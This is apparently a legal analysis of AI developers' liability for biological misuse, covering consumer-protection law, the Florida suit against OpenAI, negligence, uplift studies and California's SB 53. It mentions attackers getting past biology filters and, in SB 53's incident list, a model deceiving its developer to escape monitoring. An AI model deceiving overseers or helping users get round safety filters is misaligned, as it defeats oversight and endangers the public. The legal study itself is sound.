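If someone used a model to make a toxin and released it in a railway station, a common-law fraud claim by the passengers would fail because they hadn't relied on the developer's statements. ICLE says such a claim generally requires a material misrepresentation, knowledge that it was false or misleading, intent to make someone rely on it, justifiable reliance, and a resulting injury. The passengers may never have used the model, almost none of them would have read a system card, and nothing OpenAI or Anthropic had said about classifiers would have led them to take the train.

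A passenger who subscribed to ChatGPT and had read and believed the safety page would have only a slightly stronger claim. Her reliance led her to pay for a subscription, which did not cause her poisoning, though she might claim back the fee. Lawyers could argue that the whole public relied on the declarations by not demanding stricter rules or not taking precautions, but a court would find it very hard to trace one person's injury to that reliance.

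The FTC avoids this obstacle because it doesn't have to prove reliance or act for the people who were hurt. It would argue that the developer misled its customers. The attack would prompt the investigation, but the legal injury would be the customers' loss. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency could no longer win refunds through the route to federal court it had mainly used. Other routes are slower and narrower, and a first deception case usually ends in an order to stop the deception. Breaking that order later can be expensive. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 to settle charges that it had breached an earlier order by misrepresenting its privacy practices to users of Apple's Safari browser.

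State attorneys general can avoid the reliance problem in much the same way, often with better remedies. Under Florida's consumer protection law, a court can impose up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and wilful includes cases where the company should have known that its conduct was deceptive. That is much easier to prove than the knowledge a fraud claim requires. But the practice must still be likely to mislead a consumer to the consumer's detriment, and the statute excludes claims for personal injury or death, so even a complete victory would not compensate the passengers.

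Some statutes, including one in Washington, DC, let public-interest organisations sue on behalf of consumers. Under the DC statute, a practice can break the law even if it misled no one. In 2024 the city's highest court revived such a suit by the Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, over Coca-Cola's sustainability claims. The trial judge had dismissed the suit on the grounds that the company's claims were merely aspirational. A biosecurity group could sue in the same way over a developer's pledges if it could connect them with products that consumers in the city use.

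Until 2004, California let private citizens sue companies over misleading statements on the public's behalf, even if they had not been harmed themselves. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist who did not claim that Nike had misled him sued over its statements about conditions in its overseas factories. California's Supreme Court allowed the suit to proceed, holding that the statements could be commercial speech even though Nike had made them during a public controversy. The parties later settled. In 2004, California's voters limited such private suits to people who had lost money or property, but public prosecutors could still sue.

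The Nike case also bears on a likely defence, that a developer's risk reports contribute to a debate among scientists and officials. The First Amendment protects even false statements in public debate, as ICLE stresses, but gives much less protection to advertising. Regulators would answer that the reports describe the company's own product and help to sell it. The defence would be stronger for an essay about the future of biology than for a system card released with a product.

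### Florida's suit against OpenAI

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over such claims, when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in state court. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts. Four rest on the state's consumer law and allege unfair practices, unconscionable practices, deceptive practices and the collection of children's data. Two allege negligence and gross negligence, and two allege that ChatGPT is a defective product because of its design and its lack of warnings. The last two allege fraud and public nuisance, a claim that OpenAI's conduct harms the health and safety of the community. Every count names Altman personally except the fraud count, which names only OpenAI.

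Most of the safety statements that Florida quotes are vague. OpenAI could fairly call its sentence that safety is "core to our mission" puffery. A line from its LinkedIn account, "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", is more concrete, since parents might let a child use ChatGPT because of it. Florida also alleges that OpenAI falsely claimed to put ChatGPT through adequate safety testing, an allegation about facts that witnesses and documents can establish.

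Florida uses accounts from former employees and board members, many of them published in the press, to show that OpenAI knew better. It alleges that OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google, cut months of testing to one week, and let Altman overrule staff who wanted more time. It also cites OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which it says required more evaluation than the company carried out, and reports that employees were "dismayed" at how the company treated the framework. These allegations are unproven, but they show how a plaintiff could use a published safety framework as the standard and insider testimony as evidence that the company fell short.

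According to Florida's complaint, Altman promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power to a team working on keeping advanced AI under human control, but the team received 1% or 2%. This looks like a stronger legal claim than one based on a mission statement, because a percentage leaves much less room for argument. Yet Florida includes the pledge in its account of Altman's character and does not list it among the representations it calls deceptive. One likely reason is that few consumers would have chosen ChatGPT because of it.

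OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when given unsafe requests. Florida treats this warning as proof that the company has known of the danger for years. OpenAI can cite the same passage against the deception count, because it disclosed the danger, at least to people who read technical reports. The passage therefore helps Florida more on negligence than on deception.

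The reliance problem shapes Florida's fraud count, which is limited to teenagers. It alleges that consumers believed OpenAI's claims and that minors who used ChatGPT then came to harm. The complaint also describes the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which two people died after the gunman had consulted ChatGPT, but the fraud count leaves out those victims because nobody could plausibly say that they had relied on OpenAI. Florida pursues the violence through counts that don't depend on belief, such as negligence and nuisance, and refers in its general allegations to harm that "innocent bystanders" could not avoid. People hurt in a biological attack would be in the same position as the shooting victims.

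The complaint hardly mentions biology, though Florida does quote Altman's 2023 remark that people should be nervous about an AI that could design new pathogens. The case can therefore test whether a general assurance of safety is actionable and whether insiders' accounts can defeat it, but it won't test a statement about a biology classifier.

Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson replied by calling the loss of a child "the most devastating tragedy that can happen to a family". The spokesperson accepted that pointing to the company's work would not bring a child back, and said the company was committed to getting this right. The Florida Attorney General had opened a separate criminal investigation after prosecutors read the Florida State gunman's chat logs, and it was still under way when the state sued.

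In September Uthmeier sought an injunction in the same case. *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) describes the request as an attempt to stop the company's development work. That goes well beyond the usual remedy for deception, which is to make a company correct or withdraw what it said. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled parents would still need another ground, such as nuisance, to halt its research. At the end of September the suit was still pending, and Florida had not proved its allegations.

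Eight states filed suits in October 2026. State consumer laws differ in their tests, penalties and exclusions, so where states allege deception, courts may rule differently on the same safety statement. A developer that makes one declaration for the whole country has to satisfy the strictest of these laws.

On 30 September 2026, Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The inquiry is not an accusation, but it matters here because the agency can demand internal documents, and most statements about biological safeguards cannot be checked without them. Investors also have their own remedies, and California separately prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk.

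### Could a safety refusal itself be deceptive?

The cases so far concern developers that protect people less than they claim. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which raised the opposite possibility, that a developer might interfere with a model's answers more than its customers know. President Trump had ordered the agency to explain how its law applies when states require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The commissioners voted 2–0 to publish the draft and took comments until 31 July.

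According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the FTC believes that consumers reasonably expect an AI system to aim at truthful and accurate answers, so a company that steers its system towards "unexpected objectives" and away from the user's own is likely to deceive them unless it adequately discloses this. The FTC's draft policy statement is mainly about politics. The FTC (2026) described its concern as "undisclosed ideological objectives" and gave the example of a Colorado law which, in its view, pushes companies to alter answers to avoid discriminatory results. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) distinguishes intentional steering from hallucinations, the false statements that models produce unintentionally.

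Read literally, the theory could cover a biology filter, because the developer's objective of preventing weapons overrides the user's objective of getting a laboratory protocol. But an open refusal deceives nobody, because the user can see that the system has declined. The law firm Spencer Fane (2026) also reads the draft as not applying to companies that block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks. Blocking help with a biological weapon would fit beside those examples, since making such a weapon is a crime.

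The harder cases involve lawful requests and restrictions that a user can't see. For example, OpenAI answers dual-use questions only in general terms, and a virologist who receives a general answer may think the model has no more information. Worse, a developer might give users it suspects subtly wrong instructions instead of refusing. That would clearly be steering, and a good motive would not protect the developer if Sayyed is right that motive is irrelevant to liability.

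Published safeguards could then work as a defence, because companies comply with the draft through disclosure. But Spencer Fane notes that a line in the terms of service is not enough, and that the notice must be more prominent the further the practice departs from what users expect. A system card that few customers open would probably fall short, while a message shown when the filter limits an answer would do much better.

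Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) predicts that industry will complain that the draft does not clearly define "accuracy" or "ideological objectives", and that both are hard to apply to systems that must balance accuracy with safety and security. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) objected on free-speech grounds and argued that the draft exceeds the FTC's powers. Even a final version would be guidance, so it would not bind the courts as a statute does.

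For biology, the draft would mainly discourage developers from hiding whether a restriction exists. Developers have good reason to keep the details of a classifier private, because an attacker could use them to get around it. A notice that the system limits some biology answers reveals much less, since an attacker would learn that from the first refusal.

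## Do published safeguards help the victims or the developer in an injury lawsuit?

Passengers poisoned in a railway station would recover nothing under deception law, so they would probably sue the developer for negligence, which doesn't require them to have read or believed anything the developer published. They would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by falling below the standard of care (the conduct the law expects of a reasonable firm in the same position), that the breach caused their injuries, and that courts award damages for injuries of that kind. No court is known to have applied these rules to a biological attack involving an AI model. The closest guides are lawsuits over two shootings whose perpetrators had used ChatGPT, and older cases about other dangers.

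### Did the developer owe the victims a duty?

In the United States, a company has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), this duty already applies to AI developers, although there is little case law on general-purpose models. Published safeguards help victims because they show that the developer foresaw the danger. OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody had imagined a novice using ChatGPT to make a toxin, since it rated its models High for that risk. It gave the early ratings as a precaution, but a risk can be foreseeable before anyone has proved it.

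In the lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI relies on the difference between foreseeing that somebody may misuse a product and knowing that a particular person will. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

One lawsuit says OpenAI's automated systems flagged an 18-year-old's account for gun violence eight months before she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI closed the account, but she opened another. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Canadian police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled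 them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part, though Altman has apologised for not alerting the police.

In November OpenAI told the court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities of a patient's credible threats (Field 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court established that therapists must act to protect people their patients threaten, because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. If the judge accepts OpenAI's argument, victims of a biological attack would find it hard to sue over a developer's failure to call the police, even if a classifier had flagged the attacker.

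A promise might create a duty that would not otherwise exist. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law, covers anyone who undertakes a service for another and should recognise that a third person's safety depends on it. If they do it carelessly, they are liable for the third person's physical injuries if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person, or if the injury happened because somebody relied on the undertaking. A typical defendant is a firm that inspects a factory's machines for the owner and misses a fault that later injures a worker.

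The negligent-undertaking rule is hard to apply to a biology filter because the developer runs the filter on its own product. A court would first ask whom the developer was serving. If it was serving a business customer, the victims could use the customer's reliance in place of their own. For example, a company that built a laboratory assistant on Claude might have decided against adding its own filter because Anthropic said it ran one. The victims would find it harder to show that the developer's carelessness increased the risk, since a broken filter usually leaves the public no worse off than no filter. If the attacker used an OpenAI model, the victims could reply that OpenAI would not have released it without safeguards, so the undertaking put the model within the attacker's reach. This argument is untested for AI.

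The duty under Section 324A also extends only as far as what the developer undertook to do. Anthropic undertook to put significant obstacles in an attacker's way, so victims could not use Section 324A to sue on the ground that those obstacles could be overcome. In June 2025, OpenAI said it might notify the police in egregious biological cases, which left it a choice. After the first Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, it wrote that when conversations show an imminent and credible risk to others, "we notify law enforcement". A victim could hold the company to that statement much more easily.

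Two federal defences might defeat a claim regardless of what the company undertook to do. One is the First Amendment, which OpenAI has invoked in the Florida State litigation. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow objects. The other is Section 230, which protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Courts have not settled whether it covers text that a model writes. If it does, the form of the claim could matter. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred a claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed its undertaking to remove fake profiles, but not a claim that it had broken a promise to remove them. However, Yahoo had made that promise directly to the woman who sued, and no developer has made a promise to a railway passenger.

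### Was the safeguard good enough?

Negligence law requires reasonable precautions, not perfect ones. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden is smaller than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion attack by one in 10,000. Leaving it out would be careless if it cost less than $1 million a year, including the value of the harmless research it would block. Nobody has a reliable figure for the probability, so lawyers would argue mostly about what careful developers do.

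One company's published safeguards could help another company's victims. Courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety customs as strong evidence of negligence, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they screen biology conversations in real time, so a rival that released an equally capable model without screening would have to explain why. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about voluntary standards, such as the US government's guidance on managing AI risk, saying they already carry legal force through negligence law.

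A company's own rules are a less certain measure of negligence. Many US courts let a jury see them but do not treat a breach as negligence in itself. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a case about a theatre's instructions to its ushers, New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule that demands more than reasonable care is not even evidence of negligence. Courts would therefore probably not hold OpenAI to the "near perfection" it believed its safeguards needed. If one of Anthropic's 133 million unfiltered exchanges had contributed to an attack, the company would be in a weaker legal position, because it had judged the filter necessary and then left it off.

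Plaintiffs are already citing a developer's published rules as evidence of what it could have done. The parents of Bowen Wan, an epilepsy patient who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT wrote her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* describes how they use the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. The rules bar the model from reproducing copyrighted text even if the user insists, but their guidance on medical advice is less binding. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a firm limit and did not build one for prescriptions. Their allegations are unproven.

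Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. If an attacker later got help that the earlier filter would have stopped, victims could point to that filter as proof that a stronger precaution was feasible. Anthropic would answer that the earlier filter also blocked much harmless work, which counts as part of the burden of using it. However, federal courts do not admit improvements that a company makes after an injury as proof of negligence.

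Admissions of weakness can also work against the developer. Anthropic has disclosed that its protection is weaker against people who need only a little guidance. That disclosure would help it against a charge of deception, but in a negligence case it would also show that Anthropic knew about the gap and released the model anyway, and Anthropic would have to justify the release.

A developer with a good record could use its published safeguards in its defense. Anthropic could show a jury its expert trials, its payments for jailbreak reports and the results of its public jailbreak challenge. If an attacker still got past a working filter, the jury might well decide that the company had taken reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry, which found that thorough records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce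 its exposure to liability. But the records would have to match what happened, and the victims' lawyers could demand the logs.

Matching industry practice would also help the developer, but it would not rule out liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Hand still held the owners responsible, because a set was cheap compared with what it could save and a whole industry may lag in adopting a useful device.

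The victims' lawyers would look for an inexpensive precaution that the AI industry had neglected, as tugboat owners had neglected radio receivers in *The T.J. Hooper*. The best candidate may be checking who users are before giving them advanced help with biology, which Anthropic called for after its 2026 misuse cases. A developer that still offered such help to everyone would have to explain why it disagreed, and saying that its competitors did the same would be a weak answer.

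### Does the attacker's crime protect the developer?

A developer would argue that the release of the toxin was an intervening cause, a later criminal act that breaks the legal link between the developer's conduct and the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues say modern courts tend to accept this argument only if the defendant could not have foreseen the misuse, and they expect the AI companies' own warnings to support a finding that it was foreseeable. Under a *Restatement* rule that fits even better, a third person's act, even a crime, does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what makes the defendant's conduct negligent. Biological safeguards exist to stop criminals, so an attack of the kind they were built to stop should not break the link.

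Judges can reach a different result, because foreseeability is a flexible idea. Some have protected gun manufacturers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over AI as they have over guns. Congress also gave the gun industry broad statutory protection in 2005, which AI developers lack. Kierans and colleagues note that the rule is stricter in nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate.

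The Florida State lawsuits may produce one of the first rulings on this question for a chatbot. CampusIDNews' *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting* lists the claims in the first suit as negligence, gross negligence, product liability and negligent entrustment (handing something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it). In October 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The plaintiffs amended their claims, and Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, reports that by 25 November OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too.

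### Would the attack have happened without the model?

Victims must also show that the attack would probably not have happened if the developer had taken proper care, so uplift becomes a question of evidence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested for uplift in the largest public laboratory trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory and received only safety training. The main measure was how many completed three linked tasks that imitate part of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a virus that is not known to cause disease.

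Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. Because so few succeeded, the researchers also pooled the results of all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that having a model made success at a typical single task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models could therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

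An uplift figure converts into a probability of causation, the chance that a person who succeeded with a model would have failed without it:

probability of causation = 1 − 1/uplift

If 100 people would succeed without a model and 140 succeed with one, 40 of the 140, or about 29%, owe their success to the model. Civil courts ask whether causation is more likely than not, so victims who relied on this figure alone would lose. They would need an uplift above 2, meaning that the model more than doubled the number of successes. US courts have used the same threshold for claims about drugs. In the 1995 appeal ruling in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, the judges required evidence that a morning-sickness medicine had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

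Results for written work are much higher. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The table applies the formula to both studies.

| Study and measure | Uplift | Probability of causation |
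| --- | --- | --- |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task, central estimate | 1.42 | 30% |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task, top of the interval | 2.62 | 62% |
| Hong and colleagues, three linked tasks, central estimate | 1.32 | 24% |
| Hong and colleagues, three linked tasks, top of the interval | 2.35 | 57% |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based tasks, central estimate | 4.16 | 76% |

The 76% figure measures help with answering questions, which is only part of making a weapon. The laboratory figures are closer to what a court would need, but they describe mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating them as a worst case for the newest systems. Their trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Because there were so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the main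 sequence.

Small advantages at each step of an attack might add up, but the trial doesn't support multiplying them. The researchers estimated an uplift of only 1.32 for completing all three linked tasks. If the 1.42 applied independently to each task, the combined uplift would be about 2.9 and the probability of causation about 65%.

The formula can also understate causation because it assumes that the model never makes anyone fail. In the trial, models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials. Suppose the model caused 20 of the original 100 to fail. Then 80 of the 140 successes would have happened anyway and the model caused the other 60, which raises its share from 29% to 43%.

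The developer can make an argument that may matter more than any of these adjustments, which is that the attacker could still have used other models. Courts ask what would have happened if this developer had taken proper care, not if every developer had. The operators of the chikungunya platform in Anthropic's report were already sending refused requests to a competitor. Even a probability of 62% falls to just below 50% if there was a one-in-five chance that the attacker would have found equally good help elsewhere. A judge might refuse to let one company escape liability by pointing to another's carelessness, but would find it harder to ignore a freely downloadable model.

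Chat logs could be stronger evidence than any average result from experimental trials. If they showed that the attacker had failed for weeks, described the problem to the model, received the solution and then succeeded, a jury could find causation regardless of the trial results. Logs full of textbook facts would favour the developer. OpenAI has already said that ChatGPT gave the Florida State gunman factual information that was widely available on the internet.

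After a biological attack, a developer would find it harder to argue that the attacker would have caused the same harm without its model. Anthropic justified its safeguards, partly with a planning trial, by arguing that a capable model gives would-be attackers help that the internet alone does not. Victims could use the same material to explain how the model made a difference. The court would be asking what the attacker would have done without the model, and the answer would be the same for every victim, so they might all lose if the logs were missing.

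### What could the victims recover, and where?

Negligence law compensates injury, so if police stopped a plot before anyone was hurt, there would usually be no claim, however badly the safeguards had failed. Businesses that closed during an evacuation might also recover nothing. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover purely financial losses from a gas leak that had driven thousands of residents from their homes.

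After a very large attack, the developer's money would limit what victims could recover. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would bankrupt it many times over. Judges have also found ways to limit liability when it would be enormous. Price-Anderson, the US law on nuclear accidents, explicitly caps what the industry pays.

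The place of trial can also affect how much victims recover. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI wants British Columbia's courts to hear those cases because the witnesses are there and the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health care and schools. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, so moving the cases there could reduce what the families receive. A developer could make the same request after a biological attack abroad, even if it had designed the safeguards and decided to release the model in California.

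### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability makes people who carry out certain very dangerous activities pay for the harm, even if they were careful. It traditionally covers activities such as storing explosives in a populated area. Frontier AI development might qualify, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to extend strict liability to new activities. Product liability is another possibility, and in some states it does not require proof of carelessness. But courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical object, and OpenAI argues in the Florida State cases that ChatGPT is not a product.

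The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, wants legislatures to settle both points. The model bill in its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm their models cause. The bill defines this as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A toxin attack that killed 20 people in a station would probably fall outside this definition.

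Under such a law, published safeguards would no longer help a developer prove that it had been careful, and victims would not need them as a standard for judging its conduct. But victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, so a bill that removes the need to prove fault would not solve the 29% problem, at least where the chat logs are missing or unclear.

The Future of Life Institute's second bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, goes further on evidence. It would classify frontier models as products and tell courts to consider, among other factors, whether the safeguards against misuse were reasonably robust to jailbreaks and whether the developer tested the model properly before release. Following a voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim. Developers would have to keep records, including logs of the model's behaviour, for six years. If relevant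 records were missing, a court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case on whether the model was defective, but this would not directly prove that the model caused the attack.

### Audits in California and defects in Europe

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, creating a voluntary system of government-approved auditors called Independent Verification Organizations. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, if someone sues a company over harm from an AI model, the company's audit under the law "is relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is not a safe harbour, which would protect any company that met set conditions. The firm says the provision's exact meaning is unclear but expects an audit to help defendants.

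An audit could also help the victims, since a court might treat a critical report as relevant. A companion law, AB 1405, requires reports on certain AI audits to describe whether the company followed its own safety standards, and auditors must keep the reports for at least ten years. If such an audit covered a biology filter, it would create an independent record for checking a claim that previously only the developer could check. California has not yet approved any auditors, and its criteria are not due until May 2027.

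The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI, so European victims won't have to argue about whether a model is a product. They must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider how the maker presents it. A developer that has announced strong protection against misuse may therefore have raised the standard that a court applies to its product.

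The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that the defect, the causal link or both are likely. The court must then presume what the victim has shown to be likely, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. A third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the company's liability to the victim.

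This may not cover a deliberate attack. Courts assess a product's safety partly by its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's explanatory text extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", but its examples, such as a tired machine operator or a child, are very different from a person making a weapon. If courts did treat a failed safeguard as a defect, the developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness when it released the model. A published list of known weaknesses would make that defence difficult.

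### Suing before an attack

In November 2026 four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a San Francisco state court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models. Their case relies heavily on statements by the companies' executives. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* mentions Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 suggestion that the chance of disaster was 25%. The groups' press release, published by the Orlando Advocate, includes biological weapons among the dangers the companies have admitted.

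The groups sued under California's unfair competition law and also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. The unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The groups say they meet this requirement because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) is a good precedent for that argument. In that case, the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet the requirement by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission.

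The executives' warnings are good evidence of what they knew, but much weaker evidence that any particular model is unlawful. Altman made his remark years before ChatGPT existed, and a general estimate of disaster does not show which precaution was missing. A company's finding that a named model could help novices make a weapon, combined with proof that the promised filter was off, would be much more specific evidence. It would also let a judge order something narrower than a halt to the whole industry's development, such as a ban on offering that model without the filter. The unfair competition law does not allow damages, so anyone hurt in an attack would still have to bring their own claim.

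## What do frontier AI laws do when a developer departs from its published framework?

Frontier AI laws, which apply to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, oblige a developer to follow its safety framework. Consumer law and negligence law do not, though they can treat the framework as evidence. California passed the first frontier AI law in the United States, SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

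### What California requires

The statute covers two groups, according to the unofficial full copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic and OpenAI are well above that threshold.

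California can penalise a large frontier developer for failing to follow its published framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's statute requires such a developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which must describe the developer's approach to ten topics. These include the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies when a model reaches them, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and its response to incidents. The statute sets no minimum for any of these, so a company may choose its own thresholds and protections.

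A company may also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any materially changed version within 30 days, with a justification. The company can therefore lawfully lower a standard if it does so openly, but it cannot ignore a standard that is still in the framework. With each new frontier model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, the role of outsiders and the other steps it took under the framework. It can do this in a system card.

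SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, and bars large ones from making such a statement about their compliance with their frameworks. The ban does not mention consumers, so California's attorney general would not need to show that the statement mattered to them. Showing that would be much of the difficulty for the Federal Trade Commission in a deception case. If OpenAI had said its checks ran on all traffic while they were off, the attorney general would have to prove that the statement was materially false and concerned the management of catastrophic risk.

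The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so sincerely believing an absurd claim would not be enough. As in an FTC case, OpenAI's defence of "cannot cause severe harm" would probably depend on its unpublished assessment. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misread its own framework could use it to defend saying that it complied, but not to defend failing to comply.

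The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to recover it. The statute does not explain how to count violations. If a framework promised a filter on every conversation and the filter was off for a million of them, the state might argue for a million violations and the company for one. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller ones are also barred from making false statements but do not face this fine.

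Employees have a separate right to sue over retaliation. A frontier developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for catastrophic-risk work who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or federal authorities. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

SB 53 does not let victims sue under it, but they might use a breach in a negligence suit, because its duties add to those under other law. California courts presume negligence if a defendant broke a statute, the breach caused the injury, and the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the victim from that kind of injury. The developer would argue that SB 53 is about transparency, and that a company that chose a strict framework should not face a stricter negligence test than one with a lax framework. No court is known to have ruled on this.

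### Two invented incidents

Suppose a man with no scientific training gets past a model's filter, learns how to make a toxin and prepares to release it in a railway station. Police arrest him before he does, and nobody is hurt, but the amount he made could have killed several hundred people.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have been involved in one of three ways, and the relevant one here is providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The plot would probably be evidence of such a risk, and the developers' own warnings make the risk foreseeable.

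But the plot would probably not be a critical safety incident, which is what a developer has to report. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

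The man in this example used the model as an ordinary customer and harmed nobody. California also requires a developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, that duty doesn't cover the plot either, because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident. An official might argue that making the weapon was itself a harm, but the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and property damage. For the same reason, the law would not have required Anthropic to report any of the five biological cases it chose to publish in 2026.

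The attorney general could still act against the developer of the model used in the plot. If the developer promised a filter in its framework and that filter was not running, it broke the law whether or not anyone was hurt.

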